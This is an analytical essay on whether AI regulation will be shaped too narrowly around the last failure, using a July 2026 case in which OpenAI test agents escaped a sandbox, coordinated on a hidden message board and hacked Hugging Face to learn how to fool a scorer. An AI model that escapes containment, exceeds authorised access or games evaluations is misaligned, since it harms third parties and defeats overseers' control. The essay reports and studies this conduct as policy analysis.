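# Will AI Safety Regulation Be Built Around the Last Incident?

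## The question, its terms and the incident of July 2026

According to an old saying, generals always prepare for the last war and then have to fight a different one. Nobody knows who said it first. O'Toole (2026), in *Proverb Origin*, found a version from November 1919 by the English journalist Robert Blatchford. Over the next twenty years, other writers used it to criticize statesmen, naval experts and military correspondents. By 1938 somebody had credited it to Georges Clemenceau, who led France at the end of the First World War.

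France in 1940 is the usual example. The country had spent heavily on the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications on its eastern border, and lost to a fast German attack within weeks. *Lessons from the Past*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, attributes the defeat to French military doctrine, which rested on a mistaken view, formed after the First World War, of how new technology would change war.

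The historian Williamson Murray called the saying a myth, in a passage that Woodford (2016) reproduces in *The Uncongenial Lessons of Past Conflicts*. Murray thought that armies mostly study whatever makes them feel comfortable, skip the awkward lessons of the last war, and then relearn them in combat with heavy losses. Preparing for the last war can also be sensible. American Heritage's *Fighting The Last War, and the Next One* opens by arguing that the last war was a fair guide to the next in the long age of black powder and sailing ships, because weapons barely changed. The trouble comes when conditions change between wars, and AI changes much faster than those weapons did.

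Lawmakers who write rules for AI could make the generals' mistake. Leicht's *A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay on whether governments are ready to regulate AI, begins with the fall of Singapore in the Second World War. The British had heavy guns ready for an attack from the sea to the south, but the Japanese came overland from the north. A similar failure in AI law might begin with AI systems breaking out of a hacking test and attacking a company. A legislature responds with a law on hacking tests that specifies how each test must be isolated. A year later, criminals steal a powerful model from a developer's servers, or a model already on sale helps someone make a pathogen, and the law covers neither.

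Within days of the incident of July 2026, people on opposite sides were already making this complaint. Two members of Congress proposed a "kill switch" for rogue models the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that this addresses the problem of a machine that is too powerful, when the problem was a company that had turned off its own safeguards and built its containment badly, with no outside oversight. CEPA, a think tank wary of new AI rules, warned that Brussels and Washington were both about to learn the wrong lessons, since safety restrictions on commercial models had hindered the defenders during the attack. Each side can accuse the other of preparing for the last incident instead of the next one. Judging between them requires a test that does not depend on how much regulation one wants.

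### A test for fixation

Fixation here means shaping rules to the details of one past failure, so that other likely failures go uncovered. A rule shows fixation if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. Trigger: one event prompted the rule.
2. Copying: the rule repeats that event's details, so that it would stop applying if those details changed.
3. Omission: the rule leaves out other failures that were foreseeable when its authors wrote it.

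An incident can prompt a rule without the rule being built around it. Suppose a toaster starts a fire in an office kitchen, and a month later the town council requires every workplace to have smoke alarms and two clear exits. The toaster fire prompted the rule, but the rule would work just as well against a fire in the wiring. This is ordinary learning from experience, and most safety rules probably began this way.

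Now suppose the council instead bans that make of toaster from office kitchens. This rule meets the trigger and copying conditions. Whether it also meets the omission condition depends on the town's other rules. If a good fire code already covers wiring, heaters and exits, the ban is a small, harmless addition. If the town has no fire code, and the fire brigade has been reporting wiring fires for years, the ban is a clear case of fixation. So the omission condition has to apply to the whole body of law on a subject, and a single narrow statute is weak evidence of fixation.

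The word "foreseeable" also needs care, because nearly everything looks foreseeable after an accident. Foreseeability should be judged from the record on the day the rule passed, by checking whether a smaller event of the same kind had already happened and whether people with relevant knowledge had described the failure in specific terms and thought it likely. AI safety researchers have imagined a great many disasters, so if a mention anywhere were enough, every law would fail the test. The test also doesn't settle whether a narrow rule was worth passing, since it may have been the only one with enough votes.

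Doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how it will fight. A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong; toaster fires and wiring fires are two failure modes of an office building. A failure mode is novel if no earlier event of that kind is on record. Anticipation is preparing for a failure that has not yet happened, as the council would have done if it had required smoke alarms before any fire.

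Two kinds of event matter for how rules come about. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely seen event that puts a problem on the political agenda. A precursor event is an earlier, smaller event with the same cause as a later accident. Legislators hear about focusing events from the news, but precursors are often visible only to the people who run the system, and even they may not recognize them.

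Armies are a useful comparison for AI regulators because they spend years preparing for rare events and get little feedback in the meantime. An exercise cannot reproduce an enemy who is trying to win, so an army may go decades without finding out whether its doctrine works. How far the comparison holds is debatable, since some armed forces have changed a great deal in peacetime.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

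On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of the infrastructure behind its live service. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its services' credentials, but the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. The break-in was unusual because an AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. An agent is an AI model that takes actions on a computer without a person directing each step. The company's log of the attack held more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind them, and it reported the matter to law enforcement.

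On July 21, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, said that the agents were its own. It had been running an internal test of how well its models could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released widely less than two weeks earlier, and a more capable, unreleased model. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were meant to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI said at the time that the agents were fixated on the test and were trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database.

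Five weeks later, on August 26, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each published a longer account. For its account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had been communicating on a message board they had made themselves. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11 and wound down the next day as many of the agents' runs ended.

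METR also revised the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator can read the purpose they gave for each step. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the test. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read about the test online, and they reasoned that the automatic scorer would also check how they got their answers and disqualify them for cheating. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. METR concluded that this was the main reason for the attack, more than any wish to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not include that check, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier.

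They also recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned task. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and a few words later returned to the goal of finding a solution.

OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any non-public information, though METR reported that it had marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running AI models and used about $400,000 worth. There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The count of agents rests largely on a copy of the message board itself and seems fairly solid. The finding about motive is less certain because it depends on a reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI's August account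 differs somewhat in emphasis. It names looking up solutions online as a primary driver and adds that many agents continued because of their reasoning about the scorer.

The damage was limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems, which finally set off the alarm there on July 19. The next day, OpenAI connected that activity to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

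### Warnings before July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts its timeline on May 12, two months before the attack, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26 an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour late that month. Axios reported that on June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and that the staff on call traced it to agents using a message board and decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team then blocked one route the agents had used, withdrew some exposed credentials and rebuilt the service that had failed, which happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had found other ways to the internet and had a new message board.

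That repair looks like fixation on a small scale. One event triggered it, and it dealt with the route the agents had taken. It did not address the more general failure of agents cooperating without permission and continuing to look for a way out. One team at OpenAI had already seen that failure, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board. OpenAI also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

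The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that people outside the company had warned of something like this for years. Some security experts had predicted that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point to more specific evidence, a METR report from a few months earlier which found that AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. They also say that the state laws on reporting AI incidents, all of them older than the attack, arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. If so, a law can miss a foreseeable failure even when it was not built around an earlier incident.

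On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. By then, Anthropic and Meta had reported break-ins by their own models.

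The incident was clearly a focusing event, and it gave legislators many details to copy, such as a hacking test, a sandbox, an unreleased model and agents that conspire. Some of those details were still changing while people drafted bills. The first bill appeared on July 22, when the public explanation was that the agents had been trying to steal answers. METR gave a different account five weeks later. Other failures were also under discussion that July. Arnold and Llerena say developers should have to report the theft of a model even if no harm has followed, and they ask for reports on advanced capabilities in biology as well as hacking. A law from the second half of 2026 that covers only escapes from hacking tests would have trouble passing the omission part of the test, unless other laws already cover the other failures.

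## The case that rules will be shaped to the last incident

Legislators could fixate on the last incident even if everyone involved behaved sensibly. An incident draws their attention from other business to one problem, and someone who already has a proposal presents it as the answer. The public, with a vivid example in mind, overrates the chance of a repeat. Officials expect voters to forgive a new kind of failure more easily than a second failure of the same kind. So they pass a rule against a repeat, and an agency hires people who are still enforcing it when a different failure occurs.

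Scholars developed the parts of this argument separately, in studies of oil spills, toxic waste and everyday politics in Washington. The evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

### How an incident reaches the agenda

Legislators can deal with only a few problems at a time. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland tried to explain why some earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents changed what governments worked on and others didn't. His book is the main source for the theory of focusing events. A focusing event exposes a harm and the prospect of more like it. It also brings together people who want the government to act, some of whom may have been making the same complaint for years.

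By July 2026, people had already described many ways AI could go wrong. The Hugging Face attack made one of them a real case, with a date, a victim and a log of 17,000 events. A committee that holds a hearing on the attack will mostly call witnesses who know about sandboxes and hacking tests, and it probably won't hear from an expert on engineered pathogens until later. The bias starts before anyone drafts a rule, because sudden, public failures get hearings, while slow or private ones, such as the early signs at OpenAI in May, don't.

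Birkland's theory has limits. The effect of focusing events varies between policy fields and over time, according to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, and some disasters never become focusing events. An issue can also reach the agenda without leading to a law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, asks why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas. Attention would matter less if a legislature or agency had to review every serious AI risk on a fixed schedule, whatever was in the news. Several very different incidents in quick succession might also weaken the effect, since no single one would dominate. So far the incidents have been fairly similar, since Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their models.

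According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), many researchers expect that strict and costly measures will become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses, which they call warning shots.

### Who has a proposal ready

Attention alone doesn't produce a rule, because somebody has to supply the text. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government, gives the best-known account of where the text comes from. Kingdon described three largely independent "streams": problems competing for attention, proposed solutions, and political conditions such as who holds office. Occasionally the three come together for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window, and a proposal can then become law.

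The proposals are usually old. In the extracts that make up the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon describes specialists trying out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, often for years, while the ideas change and combine. He called this slow persuasion "softening up". The people who push a proposal, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). When a suitable problem appears, they attach their solution to it. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney 2018) stresses that attention jumps from issue to issue, while a workable solution takes years or decades to develop, so by the time a window opens it is too late to start writing one.

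This supports the case for fixation in two ways, though both are inferences from Kingdon rather than his findings. First, several policy entrepreneurs will usually be waiting with different proposals, and the one who can say "this would have stopped it" has an advantage, so a window favors proposals that fit the incident. Second, if nobody has a draft ready, legislative staff have a few weeks to write one, and the most detailed material they have is the account of what just went wrong.

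DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied Kingdon's framework, in fields from health to sport. They also report a long-standing criticism that researchers who use the framework share its vocabulary but don't define or measure its concepts in the same way. A theory applied that loosely can explain almost any law after it passes, but it's much less clear that anyone could use it to predict which proposal will win.

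### Why one example outweighs many possibilities

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It's sensible when time is short, but it gives too much weight to a failure that was on the news last week and too little to one that has never happened. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that the heuristic often determines which risks people take precautions against, regardless of their size.

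*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this shortcut can lead to public alarm. Someone voices a fear, and people who know little about the subject believe it because others seem to. Others have doubts but repeat the fear anyway to avoid looking callous. Each new voice makes the fear more familiar and so more believable. Kuran and Sunstein called this process an availability cascade and noted that activists, companies and officials often try to start one.

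Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there by 1953, and the town later built a neighborhood over and around it. The canal overflowed in 1976. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that the chemicals it had found were not at threatening levels, but a local campaign kept the story in the news. That August, New York's health commissioner declared an emergency, and President Carter did the same within days. Early the next year, researchers told Congress of very high rates of miscarriage and disease. Other scientists later discredited those figures, but at the time anyone who urged caution risked fierce criticism.

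In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, with $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Yet by 1982 the EPA had taken 6,000 samples of soil, air and water and found no evidence of environmental contamination. A 1987 EPA study found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites as the worst environmental problem, ahead of pesticides, radioactive waste and indoor air pollution. Kuran and Sunstein think cascades help explain why some American safety rules cost about $100,000 per life saved and others more than $10 million.

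They wrote as critics of this kind of lawmaking, and their reading of the health evidence is from 1999. Their footnotes also cite an article by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling that is skeptical of the cost figures. But the argument depends on only one part of the Love Canal story, that Congress and the public focused on one category of risk because of one place and kept spending money on it for years.

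Kuran and Sunstein say that cascades can also do good by forcing governments to deal with a neglected problem. A cascade depends heavily on the first reports. If the first news about a spill is reassuring, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish and the fear never spreads. The first explanation of the July 2026 attack stood for five weeks before METR revised it. To slow cascades, Kuran and Sunstein recommended peer review, cost-benefit analysis, a congressional committee on risk and a public website with reliable information about dangers.

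*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) criticizes Sunstein's account of public fear and gives culture much more weight. If it is right, the same event may alarm one group and leave another unmoved, rather than panicking everyone together. People drew opposite lessons from the July attack, which fits this fairly well.

### Blame for a second time

Officials have their own reasons to care about a repeat of the last incident. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters feel losses more strongly than gains. A study by Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan, reported in The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, offers some support. They gave elected officials data on how well public services were doing, and the officials became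 more willing to hold managers responsible only when the results were bad.

A senator who votes for a broad AI law gets little credit for the accidents it prevents. If the senator did nothing after the July 2026 attack and the same kind of attack happens again, an opponent can easily campaign on that inaction. After a completely new kind of failure, the senator can at least say that nobody saw it coming. So an official who wants to keep the job will prefer a rule against a repeat, even if they think a different failure is more likely.

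This is probably the weakest link in the argument. Weaver's theory is about losses and gains, and neither he nor Nielsen and Moynihan compared blame for a repeated failure with blame for a new one. Other studies suggest that blame depends on who is blaming whom. *In the wake of public crises* (Marvel, 2014) found this in people's views of who was at fault after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* describes research in which people imagined disasters that had never happened and blamed them more on a president they opposed. If blame mostly follows party loyalty, preventing a repeat won't protect an official much.

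### Why a rule outlasts its reason

Once a rule on hacking tests exists, an agency hires inspectors who know about those tests, and developers hire compliance staff and buy software to pass the inspections. These people's jobs and budgets now depend on the rule, and a company that has already paid to comply may be happy to see its competitors pay too. Kuran and Sunstein add that someone who comes to doubt an established policy has little reason to speak up, since doing so is unpopular and one voice rarely changes anything. They conclude that a policy can survive long after scientists have discredited the evidence for it.

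The historical examples are mixed. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-powered vehicle. Parliament did not repeal it until 1896, well after steam and petrol vehicles were on the roads. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from AEI, a think tank that worries about a rush to regulate AI, argues that the British were imposing on engines a limit they would have liked to impose on horses. But Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 and repealed it two years later. The essay collection *Policy shock* offers better evidence than these two traffic laws. It examines how regulators acted after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises.

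Legislators can make a rule easier to change by setting an expiry date or by giving an agency rulemaking authority, the power to fill in or change the details without a new law. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a federal cybersecurity agency this authority, letting it decide which companies, models and incidents the act covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Rulemaking authority helps only if the agency uses it, and its staff face the same headlines and blame as everyone else.

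### A worked example

A rule fitted to the last incident can reduce total risk less than a general measure would, although it might still be the right choice. Suppose AI can fail in ten equally likely and equally harmful ways, one of which has just happened, and legislators have time to pass only one bill. A rule that cuts the risk of that failure by 90% cuts total risk by 9%, because that failure is a tenth of the total. If a general measure, such as regular outside audits of how developers test and secure their models, cuts each of the ten risks by only 20%, total risk falls by 20%.

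Now suppose that failures of the last kind make up 60% of future risk. The fitted rule cuts total risk by 54% and wins easily. The two options are equal when the share of the last kind, multiplied by 0.9, comes to 0.2, which happens at a share of about 22%. More generally:

break-even share = (cut from the general measure) ÷ (cut from the fitted rule)

"Share" here means share of expected harm, so a rare but terrible failure can have a large one. The break-even share depends heavily on how well the general measure works. If audits are mostly paperwork and cut each risk by only 5%, it falls below 6%, and the fitted rule is better even when all ten kinds of failure are equally likely.

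A standard rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates each kind of failure's share of incidents by giving every kind one imaginary past incident and then adding the real ones. With ten kinds and one real incident, the kind that occurred has two incidents out of eleven, or 18%, which is still below the break-even point. After a second real incident of the same kind, it has three out of twelve, or 25%, and the fitted rule becomes the better choice. Someone who expects AI failures to cluster heavily should begin with much smaller imaginary counts. If each kind starts with a tenth of an incident, a single real one raises its share to 55%.

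The blame argument assumes that voters punish officials more for a repeat than for a new failure. In the earlier example of ten equally likely failures, the fitted rule becomes the safer choice for the official once the punishment for a repeat is about 2.6 times as heavy, even though that rule reduces the public's risk by less than half as much as the general measure.

Legislators can do both, which would cut the total by about 27% if there were ten equal risks. They have to choose only when attention is short, as Birkland's and Kingdon's work suggests it will be.

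The case for "yes" therefore depends on how often failures repeat. Focusing events, cascades and blame may explain why legislators would write a rule fitted to the last incident, but that rule is a mistake only if the next failure is usually of a different kind, or if the general measure available would work better.

### Reforms that were waiting for an incident

Kingdon's theory can also support the opposite prediction. If a proposal has been circulating for years before an incident opens the window, its drafters can't have based its details on that incident, which only helps it win the votes to pass.

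The Superfund law is an example, though Kuran and Sunstein use it to show the harm that cascades do. They report that the EPA was working on an ambitious law about contaminated sites before Love Canal became national news in 1978. The publicity was crucial to getting it through Congress. The law applied to abandoned waste sites in general and would have worked the same way for a different town or different chemicals. So it does not meet the copying condition for fixation, although the cascade may well have pushed spending on waste far above what the risk deserved.

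This objection shows that an incident doesn't have to lead to a narrow rule, but it doesn't show that general reforms usually win. Legislators in a hurry may pass only the parts of a long draft that match the news and drop the rest as too controversial. The drafts may also be responses to older incidents, in which case the law still prepares for a past failure, though not the latest one.

So a lot depends on which drafts already exist. Mengesha, writing before the July attack, found that AI governance work focused heavily on prevention, such as testing models and setting conditions for their release, and offered few proposals for how companies and governments should act together once prevention had failed. The leading developers' safety policies dealt with each hazard separately and had no clear plan for, for instance, a cyberattack that disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems. A legislature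 that relied on this work could pass a law that covered much more than hacking tests but still barely addressed emergencies.

Comparing a law with drafts and bills written before the incident can help distinguish the two outcomes. If a provision appears in the older drafts, the incident created an opportunity to pass an existing proposal. A provision that appears only afterwards and repeats the incident's details is much better evidence that lawmakers fixated on the incident.

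## Three rival views: study incidents, regulate before them, or wait for harm

Three groups worry more about other problems than about fixation on the last incident. Some historians and lawyers think institutions learn too little from past failures. Others, including the heads of two leading AI companies, want limits in place before the first disaster, because it may be too large to learn from. A third group expects rules against imagined harms to be wrong and hard to remove, and would rather watch closely and act on evidence.

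### Institutions that study failure too little

Williamson Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, told a Pentagon audience that the saying about the last war was backwards because armies rarely study the last war at all. He counted only two major efforts to learn from the First World War, one German and one American. An army that looks only for comfortable lessons can find support for a favorite weapon in almost any war. Its doctrine may then seem to be based on the last war even though nobody examined that war honestly.

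Murray said that even with study, military leaders always get part of the future wrong, so they should aim to be less wrong than the enemy and then adapt faster. He borrowed the historian Michael Howard's comparison of them to a surgeon who stops operating for twenty or thirty years, reads books and practices on rubber dummies, then returns to real patients. Honest notes on the last real operation would be very valuable to that surgeon.

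It can be hard to tell whether an incident was studied too little or fixated on. OpenAI's narrow repair in early July 2026 looked like fixation, but on Murray's view the company had studied its own outage too briefly. A longer investigation would probably have found the agents' message board. Both explanations may be right, since a hurried study is likely to pick up the surface details of a failure and miss its cause.

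Arnold and Llerena, legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), make a parallel case for AI. Companies know far more than governments about how their models fail, and governments can't learn from incidents they never hear about. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report whatever would most change the government's view of the risks, including unexpected behavior and security failures that have not yet hurt anyone. They also want reports to cover models that companies use internally and haven't released. Existing state laws arguably require a company to report an event only after establishing that the event shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of a report is to find this out.

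To avoid fixating on familiar incidents, they would give an agency narrow rulemaking authority to change the list of reportable incidents. Reports of one type matter less once people understand it well. They also warn that if a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, the company gains by doing fewer of them.

Murray's own evidence is a problem for this plan, because an agency that reads reports selectively will still do so when it has more of them. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board and still let the test continue.

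Murray also admitted that the officers of the 1920s had an advantage. Combined-arms tactics, submarine warfare, strategic bombing and even carrier warfare had all appeared in an early form by November 1918, so officers could learn about the next war by studying the last. Before 1914, however, the industrial revolution was changing war in ways that nobody clearly understood. Incident reports should help a lot if AI's next failures have already appeared on a small scale, as the July attack had by May. They would help much less against, say, the first use of a model to make a pathogen, which might happen without any earlier incident to report.

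### Rules before the first disaster

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doubts there is time to learn from a large failure. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had happened. He conceded that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

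If that's right, a legislature that waits for an incident serious enough to make it act will act too late. But the argument also depends on an incident, because Amodei took a real event and imagined agents that behaved the same way but were more capable. He also didn't think it would have been useful to slow down much earlier. When people called for a pause in 2023, he writes, the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. So he wants rules after the first models that show what a disaster might look like, but before the disaster itself.

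In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarized them for Newsweek:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
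2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. For a set period, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones.
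5. The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

These proposals do fairly well on the test for fixation. The July attack helped prompt them, but they don't repeat its details and would apply equally to a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The fourth principle is clearly anticipatory, since Amodei says no AI can yet do what the principle is meant to prevent.

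Amodei wants a law because voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and delayed training its next model from November to January. Amodei still opposes a pause because he considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic sells AI, and he acknowledges that critics have accused it of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favor.

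Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, the length he suggests to begin with, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is very uncertain and assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in the models. In the same modeling, delaying a training run by six weeks delays full automation by only two or three days. Lifland thinks that making very powerful AI safe will take many years of slower progress, more than the American lead over China allows, so he wants a pause and a serious attempt at an international deal.

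Lifland supports the power to block models but expects the decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so primitive. This may be the hardest practical problem for anyone who wants to regulate before a disaster. An official would have to stop a valuable product over a harm that had never happened, and the company would have strong reason to dispute the forecast.

### A limit on capability

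One way around that problem is to regulate how capable AI becomes, which doesn't require forecasting exactly what will go wrong. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, becomes relative to people. According to Downes (2026), these limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes thought this amounted to having no limits at all.

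OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a yardstick called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word in a test passage (strictly, each fragment of a word), the model gives a probability to what actually comes next:

loss = the average of −ln(probability given to the actual next word)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the right word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to go below certain perplexity levels until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who admits that publishing the figures helps competitors but says the need for shared safety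 measures outweighs that.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity also gives some support to Amodei's sense of urgency. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed figures OpenAI published for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the figures may not describe progress on other kinds of text equally well.

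On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve and replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that loss describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the second, reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and learns from scores. According to Lorica, Anthropic objected that a limit based on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and let them spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

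The second stage can add a lot of capability. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The gains from more of that training might not justify the risk to safety. The July agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, and training on scores may well encourage that sort of behavior.

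In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same pattern held for the leading companies' private models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov doubts that the pattern can be assumed to hold there.

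Larsen, Lifland and Westover add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a company could cheat. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite even though it might be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also save any better training methods they found during the limit and use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway because they think some delay is better than none and expect the standard to improve over time.

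So a cap on perplexity alone could be fixated too, because its details would come from the way AI used to improve and it would miss the route that produced o3. Pachocki's proposal is less exposed to this problem because it refers to perplexity "and other measurements", but those other measurements would have to capture much of the progress that perplexity misses.

### Waiting for evidence

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by a chartered engineer who writes under the name prof serious, argues that an early rule based on conjecture may restrict the experiments that would test the conjecture, and so preserve the uncertainty used to justify the rule. Companies also build their systems around a rule, and undoing those design choices may be much harder than repealing it.

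The alternative is an "observatory", a technical body that would receive data and reports of incidents and near misses, with a direct route to regulators who could act quickly. This is more active than "waiting" suggests, because evidence from tests and near misses would be enough for action before anyone was hurt, and prof serious accepts preventive rules with a credible technical basis. The observatory could have acted on the warning signs at OpenAI in May if OpenAI had reported them. It might not have done so voluntarily, and Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that don't. Evidence-based AI policy therefore probably needs a law that makes companies disclose the evidence.

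The case against early statutes is stronger when the rules are hard to change. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call such statutes "sticky". One of their examples is a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric, which in effect became a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health people understood only later. In another, legislators in California and New York used the amount of computing power that went into training an AI model to decide whether their bills would cover it. They meant to cover only the very largest models, but Dickinson and Frazier say many more have passed the threshold or soon will.

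They suggest three remedies if legislators insist on acting. A law could expire unless the legislature renews it, take effect only when the agency has the staff to enforce it, and require a later review of its results. But they doubt legislators will adopt these remedies, because voters reward visible action. They would rather rely on courts, which can apply old standards such as reasonable care to new facts. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, Chisholm cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy its chatbot had made up. Chisholm also argues that real risks are often ones few people foresaw, so rules written in advance tend to miss them.

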